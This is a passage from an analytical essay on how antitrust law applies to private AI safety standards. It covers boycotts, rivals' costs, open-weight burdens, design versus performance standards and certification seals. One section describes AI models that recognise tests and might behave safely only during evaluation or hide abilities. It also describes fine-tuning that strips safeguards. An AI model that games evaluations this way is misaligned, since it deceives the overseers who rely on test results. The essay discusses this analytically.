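*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) shows how far private enforcement can go. The Guild's members designed and made women's dresses. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, they refused to sell to stores that stocked the copies. In 1936 they made more than 60 percent of American sales of women's garments priced at $10.75 or more wholesale, so a fashionable store could hardly do without their dresses. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate.

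The Guild hired shoppers to look for copies in stores, and ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It circulated cards naming the stores that would not cooperate, and fined members who sold to them. The members argued that they were protecting themselves and the public from piracy. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, and said the FTC had been entitled to exclude evidence about how reasonable the scheme was. Even if copying had been unlawful, private companies could not set up their own courts and punishments to stop it.

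The Court would probably not condemn every joint refusal so quickly today. It has since explained, in language the Fourth Circuit quotes, that per se illegal boycotts have often cut off a supply, facility or market the victim needed to compete, and that the companies behind them were often dominant. That description still fits the Guild. A standards body can impose milder penalties, such as withdrawing its seal of approval, that leave the company free to keep selling its product.

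### Brand-safety standards in advertising

Advertisers do not want their ads to appear next to terrorist videos or racist posts. In 2019, members of the World Federation of Advertisers, including Mars, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which published common categories of harmful content. An advertiser could use these brand-safety standards to decide where to spend its money, and the legal dispute is over whether the companies also made those spending decisions together.

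X, Elon Musk's social media company, sued the Federation and several advertisers in 2024 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). X alleged that they had used GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising from it because of how it moderated content. The Federation shut GARM down days after X sued.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit in March 2026. She found that X had alleged neither harm to competition nor an antitrust injury, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*. Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm that defended one of the advertisers, quotes her view that X complained only that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". Boyle also considered whether the advertisers had meant to help other social media companies, but found that X had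 not supported this possibility, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026).

X appealed, and several outsiders have criticized the decision. The Institute, which did not take X's side on the outcome, argues that the judge confused antitrust injury with the separate question of whether the boycott actually hurt competition. In its view, a court considering antitrust injury should assume that the boycott was illegal and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the part that reduced competition. By that measure, X has a claim to antitrust injury because it says that a group of powerful buyers refused to buy from it. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, adds that companies that band together to get better terms from a trading partner can harm that partner directly, even if it does not compete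 with any of them.

The Justice Department also supports X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The Federation had already left the case by settling with X in July, when it agreed not to bring back GARM or set up anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). The appeal continued against 10 advertisers. In November, Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands asked the Fifth Circuit to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X had sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

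The dismissal gives standards bodies only limited reassurance. Boyle's reasons concerned harm to X and to competition, so the ruling is weak authority on when members who use a common standard have agreed to enforce it. The suit also ended GARM, even though X has so far lost in court.

In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom accept an order forbidding it to make agreements that steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. The FTC alleged that agencies had already coordinated through industry groups to keep advertising away from certain publishers, and that the merger would make such boycotts easier. Under the order, an individual advertiser can still tell Omnicom where it does not want its ads to appear.

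The FTC made the order final in September 2025. It distinguishes a client's own choice from a policy an agency adopts with others, much as Section 1 does. But Omnicom accepted the order to complete a merger, so no court tested the FTC's allegations, and the order does not bind other companies.

### If cloud providers refuse to host untested models

Suppose, finally, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google agree not to host any model whose developer has skipped SAFA's biological test. These three companies sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. A startup that skipped the test could still let people download its open-weight model, but many customers would have nowhere convenient to run it.

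The startup would have a stronger case than X. It could point to an explicit agreement and to the loss of computing power it needs to compete. It could also name competitors who would benefit. Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Like the dressmakers, the cloud providers control something other businesses need, and they would be using that control to enforce a rule that no legislature had passed.

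The providers would answer that the test protects the public from a terrible danger. After *Professional Engineers*, they would also have to show some benefit to competition, perhaps that customers would trust cloud-hosted models more. A court would then ask why the agreement had to be so broad, since the providers could have accepted an equivalent test from another laboratory or hosted untested models with extra safeguards. If the court decided that the agreement was a plain boycott by dominant companies, it might condemn it without considering the justifications or the alternatives.

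Each provider could get much the same protection by acting alone. SAFA could publish a list of the models that have been through the test, and Amazon could decide for itself to host only those models, without asking what Microsoft and Google intended to do. Section 1 would not apply to that decision, even if the other two later made the same one for their own reasons.

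## Standards that shut out or burden rivals

Even if nobody boycotts a competitor, a standard can hurt it by costing it more to comply than it costs the companies that wrote the standard. Economists call this strategy *raising rivals' costs*. A standard is exclusionary if it keeps rivals out of a market or makes it more expensive for them to compete. Many lawful standards are exclusionary to some degree, because almost any safety requirement costs some companies more than others.

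### How a costly standard can pay its authors

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A predatory pricer loses money first and can only hope to earn it back later, whereas raising a rival's costs can be profitable at once, because a rival with higher costs sells less even if it stays in business. The strategy can also cost very little. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing.

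A rule can burden rivals even if it applies to everyone. Salop and Scheffman cite an earlier analysis of *Pennington*, a case from the American coal industry. According to that analysis, an industry-wide wage agreement cost small companies more than big ones because the small companies relied more on labor and less on machinery.

In Salop and Scheffman's model, one dominant company sets the price and many small ones follow it. The strategy is profitable for the dominant company if

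ΔP > ΔAC

where ΔP is the increase in the price at which it can still sell its original output, and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost at that output. Its profit then rises by at least (ΔP − ΔAC) times the number of units it sells.

The price can rise because the small companies, facing higher costs, supply less. The size of the increase, ΔP, depends on how readily customers stop buying as the price rises. If they would stop at the slightest increase, ΔP is zero and the standard only costs its author money, however badly it hurts the small companies.

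Suppose a standard requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing and documentation, regardless of how much it sells. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions sold per year | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Price of a subscription | $200 | $200 |
| Profit per subscription before the standard | $40 | $40 |
| Compliance cost per subscription | $1 | $100 |
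| Profit or loss per subscription after the standard | $39 profit | $60 loss |

The small developer would now lose $6 million a year, so it leaves the market. If the large developer's only competitors were small developers like this one, it might then be able to charge $203 and still sell 10 million subscriptions. ΔP is $3 and ΔAC is $1, so the large developer earns an extra $20 million a year after paying for its own compliance. Its customers pay an extra $30 million.

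But if several other big developers can absorb the cost and keep charging $200, the large developer cannot raise its price. Even if it wins all the small developer's customers, it earns $4 million from them and spends $10 million on compliance, so it ends up $6 million worse off. The small developer suffers as much as before, but customers still pay $200.

The cost in this example is fixed, so it does not grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, which do grow with sales. A fixed cost gives a company that stays in the market no direct reason to charge more for its next subscription. It harms competition mainly by driving companies out or discouraging new ones from entering.

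### What a plaintiff has to prove

In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned the economics into two questions for a court: whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raised competitors' costs and, if so, whether the company could then raise its own price above the competitive level. The small developer in the example can show the first whether or not it and others like it were the main competition, but it can show the second only if they were.

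Krattenmaker and Salop wrote about contracts with suppliers. In one example, the aluminum maker Alcoa reportedly got power companies to promise not to sell electricity to other aluminum producers, even though Alcoa was not buying any electricity from those power companies. A deal like that has no apparent purpose except to hurt rivals. A safety test is harder to judge because it may also do some good.

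The two questions fit into the first step of the rule of reason, where the plaintiff must show market power and harm to competition, although courts have not adopted them as a formal test for standards. A less restrictive alternative matters only if the plaintiff makes that showing and the defendants then prove a benefit. Liebeler, responding to Krattenmaker and Salop's theory in the 1980s, observed that private plaintiffs usually lost already if they could show injury only to competitors.

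Market power would be a complicated issue if an open-weight developer sued SAFA's founders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. The founders could argue that they have no power to raise prices, citing those models as proof. The plaintiff could reply that those models keep prices down, so a standard that drove them out would hurt every customer.

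The word "unavoidably" also matters, because a developer can avoid the cost of a voluntary standard by ignoring it. A Chinese company that has never dealt with SAFA, for example, could go on publishing its weights. The cost becomes hard to avoid if large customers, insurers or cloud providers insist on compliance, or if a government writes the standard into law.

### Why equal treatment is usually lawful

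An expensive standard is usually lawful if it applies to everyone on the same terms. Large companies can spread almost any fixed cost, such as the electricity for a training run, over more sales, and antitrust law does not treat that advantage as an offense. If it did, small companies could challenge nearly every safety standard. In the table-saw case, the extra requirements did little to help SawStop's claim, partly because they applied to every manufacturer that wanted to comply.

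A costly standard can also leave customers better off. Salop and Scheffman accept that customers may gain despite a higher price if the product becomes more valuable to them. A hospital that would not buy an untested model might be willing to pay $203 for a tested one.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, considers AI safety standards ordinarily good for competition. Abbott argues that an effect on product design proves nothing by itself, because standards almost always have one, and that a court should ask whether the companies used the standard-setting process for legitimate technical aims or to exclude rivals without a sound justification.

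Salop and Scheffman show that a rule that raises every company's costs equally can still increase the whole industry's profits. For this to happen, barriers must keep newcomers out, customers must keep buying at higher prices, and the cost of producing one more unit must rise by more than the average cost. A one-time safety test does not meet the last condition, because it adds nothing to the cost of the next unit. A monitoring rule might meet it if the monitoring work grew faster than sales.

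### Evidence on compliance costs

There is little good evidence on what AI safety rules cost companies, and most published estimates concern the European Union's AI Act. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, three years before the Act took effect, and neither estimate is for frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the same figures and adds that high costs give companies a reason to look for ways around the rules.

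The burden would probably be much lighter for a frontier developer, relative to its other costs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations costs about $100 million. A bill of €400,000 would be about half a percent of that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if rules apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, compliance will be a small fraction of the cost of development. But the same bill would nearly double the costs of a startup that spends $500,000 adapting somebody else's open-weight model.

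A standard can spare that startup by exempting models trained with little computing power. For models that a company adapts from an existing one, *Defending Compute Thresholds* discusses a cutoff of 15 percent of the computing power used to train the original. For a frontier model, that much extra training would cost over $15 million, so individuals and small organizations would almost never reach the cutoff.

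Exempting companies because they are small is riskier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that small organizations can build influential and potentially dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. The report finds computing power the most attractive cost-based measure but advises against using it alone.

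### Requirements that open-weight developers struggle to meet

Some requirements burden open-weight developers whatever their budget, because meeting them takes control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the usual safety measures depend on that control. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Z.AI has an interest in workable rules for such models, but the framework still recommends lower danger thresholds for them than for closed ones.

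In an antitrust case, much would depend on the source of the burden. If open release creates a danger that closed release does not, open-weight developers have little reason to complain about having to address it. If the burden comes from the particular method the standard requires, and another method would protect the public equally well, the plaintiff can propose that method as a less restrictive alternative.

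A rule that developers must monitor how people use their models would in effect ban open release, because an open-weight developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can spot suspicious requests and close the account. Tse and colleagues suggest that the industry could look for patterns of abuse on comparable closed models, check modified versions on public hosting sites, and share warnings, but they concede that these measures would not restore full visibility. The burden comes partly from a real risk, since nobody can stop misuse without detecting it. But the rule need not put the whole duty on the original developer, because the companies that host open-weight models could do some of the monitoring.

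Hosting sites could also check users' identities before a download, or the developer could limit downloads to approved users. For a developer willing to accept such limits, most of the burden comes from the method the standard requires, and the standard could reduce it by accepting checks that someone else carries out. These checks would not stop an approved user from passing on a copy. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

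The ability to withdraw a model is different, because no other safeguard can replace it after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, learned from outside evaluations that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A standard requiring this ability would burden open-weight developers because of the risk their models pose.

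A standard can still include precautions before release instead of a recall afterwards. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI took this approach with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

An open-weight developer has reason to protect a model's weights until release. Before then, nobody may know how dangerous the model is, and a thief could do as much harm with it as with a stolen closed model. Once the developer has good reason to consider the model safe to publish, secrecy no longer protects anyone. A standard that required permanent secrecy for every frontier model, safe or not, would therefore burden open-weight developers in a way the risk doesn't require. If tests showed that a particular model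 was too dangerous to publish, the risk would require secrecy.

The strongest case for an extra burden concerns *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new data. Attackers can use it to remove safeguards, and Casper and colleagues say that enough of it can undo any model's safeguards. Some of the defenses that Tse and colleagues reviewed failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Testing only the published version therefore provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test maliciously fine-tuned versions before any release of frontier weights.

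The people who write a standard have some choice over how hard testers must try to defeat a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish several kinds of attacker, from ordinary users with published tools to groups with about as much money and computing power as the developer. Imitating the richest attackers could cost a small company far more than imitating a skilled individual. But leaving professional groups out of the tests would be unsafe, because they can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone to download.

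Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards. A standard that required these tests only of open-weight developers would need a good explanation for leaving those companies out.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This promising safeguard still works after the model is published and might cost relatively little. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for limiting knowledge of whole scientific fields than for shaping simple habits such as refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. It also does not help if a user gives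 the model the missing information. For now, a plaintiff could offer filtering as part of a less restrictive alternative, but probably not as the whole alternative.

### Entrenchment and irreversible releases

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that compliance is harder for startups because they lack the money and staff of their larger competitors. When the rules are unclear, a startup's only sensible choice may be to give up a useful project. The firm opposes any guidance that would let incumbents entrench themselves by abusing the standard-setting process.

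The firm does not oppose common standards as such. It wants the antitrust agencies to create safe harbors, categories of cooperation presumed lawful, for shared AI tests, open technical standards and the exchange of information about misuse. It particularly favors tests that are open to all, are run by a neutral organization, and reveal no prices or business plans. The safe harbors would not cover companies with market power in highly concentrated industries, so they could well exclude SAFA's founders. Those companies would face the ordinary rule of reason, without any extra suspicion.

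Andreessen Horowitz stands to gain from lighter rules for the startups it funds, and the big laboratories stand to gain from heavier rules for their competitors. The firm's comment gives no figures for the cost of safety testing, and its complaint about compliance is mostly about the cost of legal uncertainty under antitrust law. Still, the invented example above shows how even a test designed in good faith could push small companies out if nobody adjusted it to their size or to the risk of their models.

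Supporters of strict rules for open-weight models point out that a mistake is permanent. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability is more dangerous in an open-weight model because a single release reaches every kind of user at once, with no way to exclude some of them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

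Open-weight models have also come closer to the best closed ones, which makes them harder to dismiss as too weak to matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models. Other companies' open-weight models did about as well, which also supports open-weight developers' frequent argument that a new release adds little risk if people can already download something equally capable.

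The people who worry about open-weight releases also value openness. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Tse and colleagues add that open weights lower barriers to entry and help defenders who need to run a model on their own machines. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and outside audits only for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter measures for models well below the frontier.

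A SAFA standard along those lines would be fairly easy to defend in court, even if it cost open-weight developers more than closed ones. It would be much harder to defend a checklist of monitoring, identity checks and recall procedures that only closed developers could complete, especially if closed developers had written it alone and rejected workable substitutes.

### Whether safety itself justifies a restraint

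Even a real danger would not excuse a burden that exists only to suppress competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the trial judge had never decided whether such bidding would make buildings unsafe. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) recounts that the society then deleted the ban from its code. The Court had left it free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. SAFA's members likewise could not lawfully agree to keep open-weight models off the market on the grounds that cheap competition tempts everyone to skimp on safety. They could more easily defend a published test of which models keep their safeguards after fine-tuning.

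## Performance standards and design standards

A *performance standard* specifies the result a product must achieve and leaves the means open, while a *design standard* prescribes the material, component or method. Performance standards are less likely to burden open-weight developers needlessly.

A building code could require the walls between apartments to hold back a fire for two hours, which is a performance standard, or to be made of eight inches of brick, which is a design standard. A company that invents a thin panel that lasts three hours could sell it at once under the performance standard. Under the design standard, it would first have to persuade the people who write the code, who may include brick manufacturers, to change the text. The steel conduit makers in *Allied Tube* organized their vote against plastic conduit to win a similar dispute.

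Design standards have advantages. A manufacturer knows exactly what to build, and an inspector can check a wall with a tape measure. Hovenkamp points out that the refrigerator standards in *Eliason* gave manufacturers reasonable construction requirements before they put a product on the market, and gave states criteria for their own safety rules. The court upheld them, so a standard is not unlawful merely because it prescribes a design.

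Performance and design standards can be hard to tell apart. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a federal appeals court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. A standard can also be too vague for a manufacturer to test against, such as a rule that reads only "be safe."

### The official preference

Federal agencies should prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised*. Many standards mix performance and design requirements. Under the circular, agencies should choose the standard that allows the most flexibility in achieving the result, and consider whether small and medium-sized companies can comply. The accompanying explanation, *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), cites a trade statute that requires agencies to use performance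 criteria when appropriate.

International trade law has a similar rule. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base mandatory product rules on performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics, wherever appropriate. Otherwise a country could keep out imports by adopting a description of its own manufacturers' product as a safety rule.

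Neither rule binds a private body like SAFA or makes a design standard an antitrust violation. But agencies would have less reason to adopt a SAFA standard that required particular methods, and a plaintiff could propose a performance standard as the less restrictive alternative.

### The table-saw rule

The founders of SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a rule on table saws in 2003. The CPSC opened the rulemaking in 2011 and spent 14 years on it, but the rule never took effect. Although the rule specified a result rather than a design, critics said that only SawStop's technology could achieve it. SawStop's antitrust suit against its competitors failed.

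The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes a test in which a probe representing a finger moves toward the spinning blade at one meter per second. The saw passes if the cut is no deeper than 3.5 millimeters. The standards organization UL had identified 4 millimeters as the depth at which a cut to the finger becomes a serious wound. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) subtracted half a millimeter for the outer layer of skin, which the probe does not simulate.

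Emergency departments treated roughly 30,000 table saw blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, including between 3,400 and 4,800 amputations. UL's voluntary standard had required an improved blade guard since 2010, but injuries did not decline significantly. This may be partly because people remove the guards. The manufacturers' trade group analyzed 299 accidents and found that more than half of the injured users whose saws had the new guard had removed it. A study of injuries in 2017 suggested that older guards were about seven times as risky as the new ones, but the CPSC gave more weight to the national injury trend.

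The agency expected its own rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments. It estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, even though the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more.

Manufacturers could meet the limit however they liked. SawStop's system stops the blade, Bosch's pulled it below the table with a small explosive charge, and the Felder Group's uses electromagnets. When CPSC staff tested the Bosch saw, the cuts were 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters deep, well within the limit.

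But Bosch could not sell that saw in the United States, because in January 2017 the International Trade Commission had barred it from importing and selling the saw for infringing two SawStop patents. Felder offered its system only on its most expensive sliding saw. Several businesses and the Small Business Administration's chief counsel for advocacy warned that the rule would effectively create a monopoly. The CPSC replied that a performance requirement would encourage new inventions, and it proposed to give manufacturers three years to comply. It conceded that the existing suppliers might have significant market power for a time.

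In February 2024, SawStop promised to give one patent to the public on the day a rule took effect (SawStop 2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called that patent their main obstacle. A critic quoted in Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* said that without a licensing commitment, SawStop "could demand any license terms it wants".

Two members of the CPSC, Feldman and Dziak (2024), thought the promise was worth little. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* pointed out that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and had sued Felder in May over three of its other patents. The lawsuit showed that a competitor with a different mechanism could still face expensive litigation, though it did not prove that designing around SawStop's patents was impossible.

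The CPSC changed its position under new leadership, announcing in its August 2025 *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* that it would drop the table-saw rule and several others. The formal withdrawal followed on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025). FTC Chairman Ferguson (2025) supported the decision and described the rule as an attempt by the "sole patent holder" to eliminate competition. The CPSC (2026) later said it had stopped a rule that would have mandated a single patented technology.

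Both descriptions go too far, because the rule did not name a technology and two other companies had built working systems. The concern about patents was still reasonable. The National Consumers League opposed the withdrawal, citing 54,850 injuries and more than $4 billion in costs to society each year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

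SAFA could run into the same trouble if it set a limit that only one company's safeguard could meet. Before adopting the limit, it could check that at least two unrelated suppliers can meet it and are legally free to sell their safeguards. A promise to license patents would also help. Office of Management and Budget policy expects standards bodies to have licensing rules for patented technology *incorporated* into a standard. A performance standard might not incorporate any, so SAFA would need a promise that covers whatever patents a developer needs in practice to meet the limit.

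### How AI requirements fit

Some AI requirements fall clearly into one category, and others fit neither very well. The numbers in the table are examples.

| Requirement | What it specifies | Kind | How it could hurt a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties apply above 10²⁶ training operations | An input | Neither; it decides who must comply | The cutoff catches rivals and misses its authors |
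| A named classifier must screen every request | A component | Design | Equally good safeguards do not count |
| No more than 1 percent of attacks may succeed | A result | Performance | The authors choose attacks that their own models resist |
| The developer must submit a written safety case | An argument with evidence | Mixed | Reviewers accept weaker arguments from their friends |

A training-compute threshold measures an input because computing power is easier to quantify than danger. It does not specify how a developer should make its model safe. A standard that forbade training above the threshold would restrict a method of production and look much more like a design standard.

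A *classifier* here is a smaller program that checks users' requests or a model's answers for dangerous content. If a rule required a particular classifier, a company that had removed the dangerous material from its training data would still have to install it. An open-weight developer could include the classifier with its model, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. If the rule instead required "this classifier or an equally effective safeguard", companies could use other methods, provided someone could judge which were equally effective.

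A maximum success rate for attacks looks like the limit on the depth of a saw cut, but it needs more detail. Suppose each attempt to trick a model has an independent 1 percent chance of working. Someone who tries 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

So the same model could pass a test that counts single attempts and fail one that gives each attacker a hundred.

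A very low limit is also expensive to verify. If every attack in a test fails, the tester needs about 3/*p* independent attempts to be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below *p*. That means 300 attempts for a limit of 1 percent, and 30,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000. If skilled people must carry out the attacks, a small developer may not be able to afford the test, even though the standard leaves it free to choose its safeguards.

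A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer chooses both the safeguards and the evidence, so this is probably the most flexible of the four requirements. It also gives the reviewers the most discretion. A startup could have trouble proving that the reviewers had treated it unfairly, because no two safety cases are alike.

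### When test results are unreliable

The value of a performance standard depends on how well its test predicts performance in real use. Bosch complained that the CPSC's probe did not represent the human body accurately, so a saw might perform better in the laboratory than in a workshop. The agency answered in the Federal Register that its test used a circuit that imitated the body's electrical properties. It also had SawStop's data from real use, which showed more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury.

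Developers of AI tests seldom have evidence like that. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for instance, has to predict a catastrophe that nobody wants to observe. Even ordinary AI tests often measure something other than what their names suggest. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability in question, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. A threshold of 80 percent on a benchmark with these weaknesses could look precise but be a poor measure of the ability being tested.

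A product can also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

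A model that recognizes a test could cheat by refusing a dangerous request during the test and granting it a month later, or by hiding an ability that would lead to extra precautions. Recognizing the test does not prove that the model will cheat. The saw test doesn't have this problem, because a saw's electronics respond to a suitable probe as they would to a finger.

These weaknesses make the case for performance standards weaker in AI than in carpentry. If nobody can measure the result reliably, a standards body may do better to require specific precautions, such as limits on who can use a new model or monitoring after release, because an auditor can at least check whether a company took those precautions. In an antitrust case, the weaknesses would also help the defendants, because a performance standard with an unreliable test may protect the public less than the method it is meant to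 replace.

That is a reason to prescribe methods for now, but it weakens as the tests improve. SAFA could set a date for reviewing each design requirement and accept other methods when a developer has good evidence for them. Otherwise, a requirement that made sense in 2027 could keep developers from using a better precaution in 2030. The Office of Management and Budget similarly suggests that agencies can accept more than one standard to give producers flexibility and increase competition.

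### When the minimum becomes the maximum

Both kinds of standard usually set a minimum. Competitors can turn that minimum into a maximum by agreeing not to exceed it. Customers then get the same level of safety from every company, and a company with a better idea has no reason to introduce it.

The American case against the carmakers, settled in 1969, concerned something similar. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the government had encouraged the companies to work together on pollution controls. The charges also covered how the companies bought other people's patents on the equipment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970).

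A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The carmakers then spent eight months negotiating a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. States and cities asked the judge to include an admission of liability that they could use in their own suits for treble damages. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms, and the judge approved the decree without an admission.

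A later version of the decree, the 1982 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them. They could still do lawful joint research and file joint statements with regulators, but they could not agree to give up filing their own statements. This last rule matters for AI because a regulator who hears only the industry's common view may never learn that one company can do better.

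The European Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers concerns a clearer example of a ceiling. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 about cleaning nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but colluded to avoid competing to do so, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). The companies coordinated the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a urea solution their cars injected into the exhaust. A bigger tank would have let a car clean more exhaust between refills.

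The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875,189,000 in total. According to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, and all the companies acknowledged taking part. Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* describes the decision as the Commission's first penalty for an agreement on technical development. Partly for that reason, the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent. It allowed some of the cooperation, such as standardizing the opening for refilling the tank.

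The standard opening made refilling easier and left each company free to clean more exhaust than its competitors. SAFA could likewise require that no more than 1 percent of attacks in a common test succeed, while leaving each developer free to aim for one in a million and advertise the result. If the developers also agreed that none of them would go below 1 percent, because better safeguards slow down answers and annoy customers, they would be doing what the German carmakers did. An agreement to hold back a new safeguard until every developer was ready would resemble the delay that the American decree prohibited.

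In federal standards policy, the Office of Management and Budget treats "leadership standards", which exceed minimum requirements, like any other standards. SAFA could publish a stricter level alongside its minimum and let each company decide which to meet.

Even without an agreement, developers might all do only the minimum, because extra safety costs money and customers cannot see it. Section 1 would not apply to those separate decisions. SAFA could give developers a reason to exceed the minimum by publishing each model's measured results instead of only whether it passed. A hospital could then see which model did better and pay more for it.

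## Certification marks and seals of approval

Few customers will read a model's test results, and fewer could check them. Most would rather look for a seal from an organization that has already checked them. Engineers call this work *conformity assessment*, which means testing, auditing or certifying a product or company against a standard. The term also appears in the 2004 statute that limits antitrust damages against some standards bodies.

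The organization that writes a standard does not have to certify against it. ISO and IEC, for example, leave certification against ISO/IEC 42001 to private auditors, who compete for the work. Underwriters Laboratories both writes safety standards and tests products against them.

Certification can harm a competitor either when the standard is written or when it is applied. The standard might require something that only those who wrote it can supply, or the certifier might apply a reasonable standard unfairly, by testing one company's product more strictly than others or delaying its application for a year. Unfair testing is harder to detect because the published standard is the same for everyone.

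### How a seal comes to decide who sells

Suppose a startup sells an AI tool that summarizes patients' records, 50 hospitals each want it tested before they buy, and each test costs $20,000. Separate tests for every hospital would cost the startup $1 million. If all 50 accept the same seal, the startup pays $20,000 once. But hospitals that rely on the seal will probably stop doing their own tests. If the certifier then rejects the tool, the startup could lose all 50 customers at once, even if some of them would have been satisfied with it.

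The same thing can happen when an insurer covers only certified products, or when a procurement officer lists the seal as a requirement. Nobody has to intend to harm the startup. The seal saves each of these people work, and a refusal to certify does more damage as more of them rely on it.

### Radiant Burners: a seal, and then no gas

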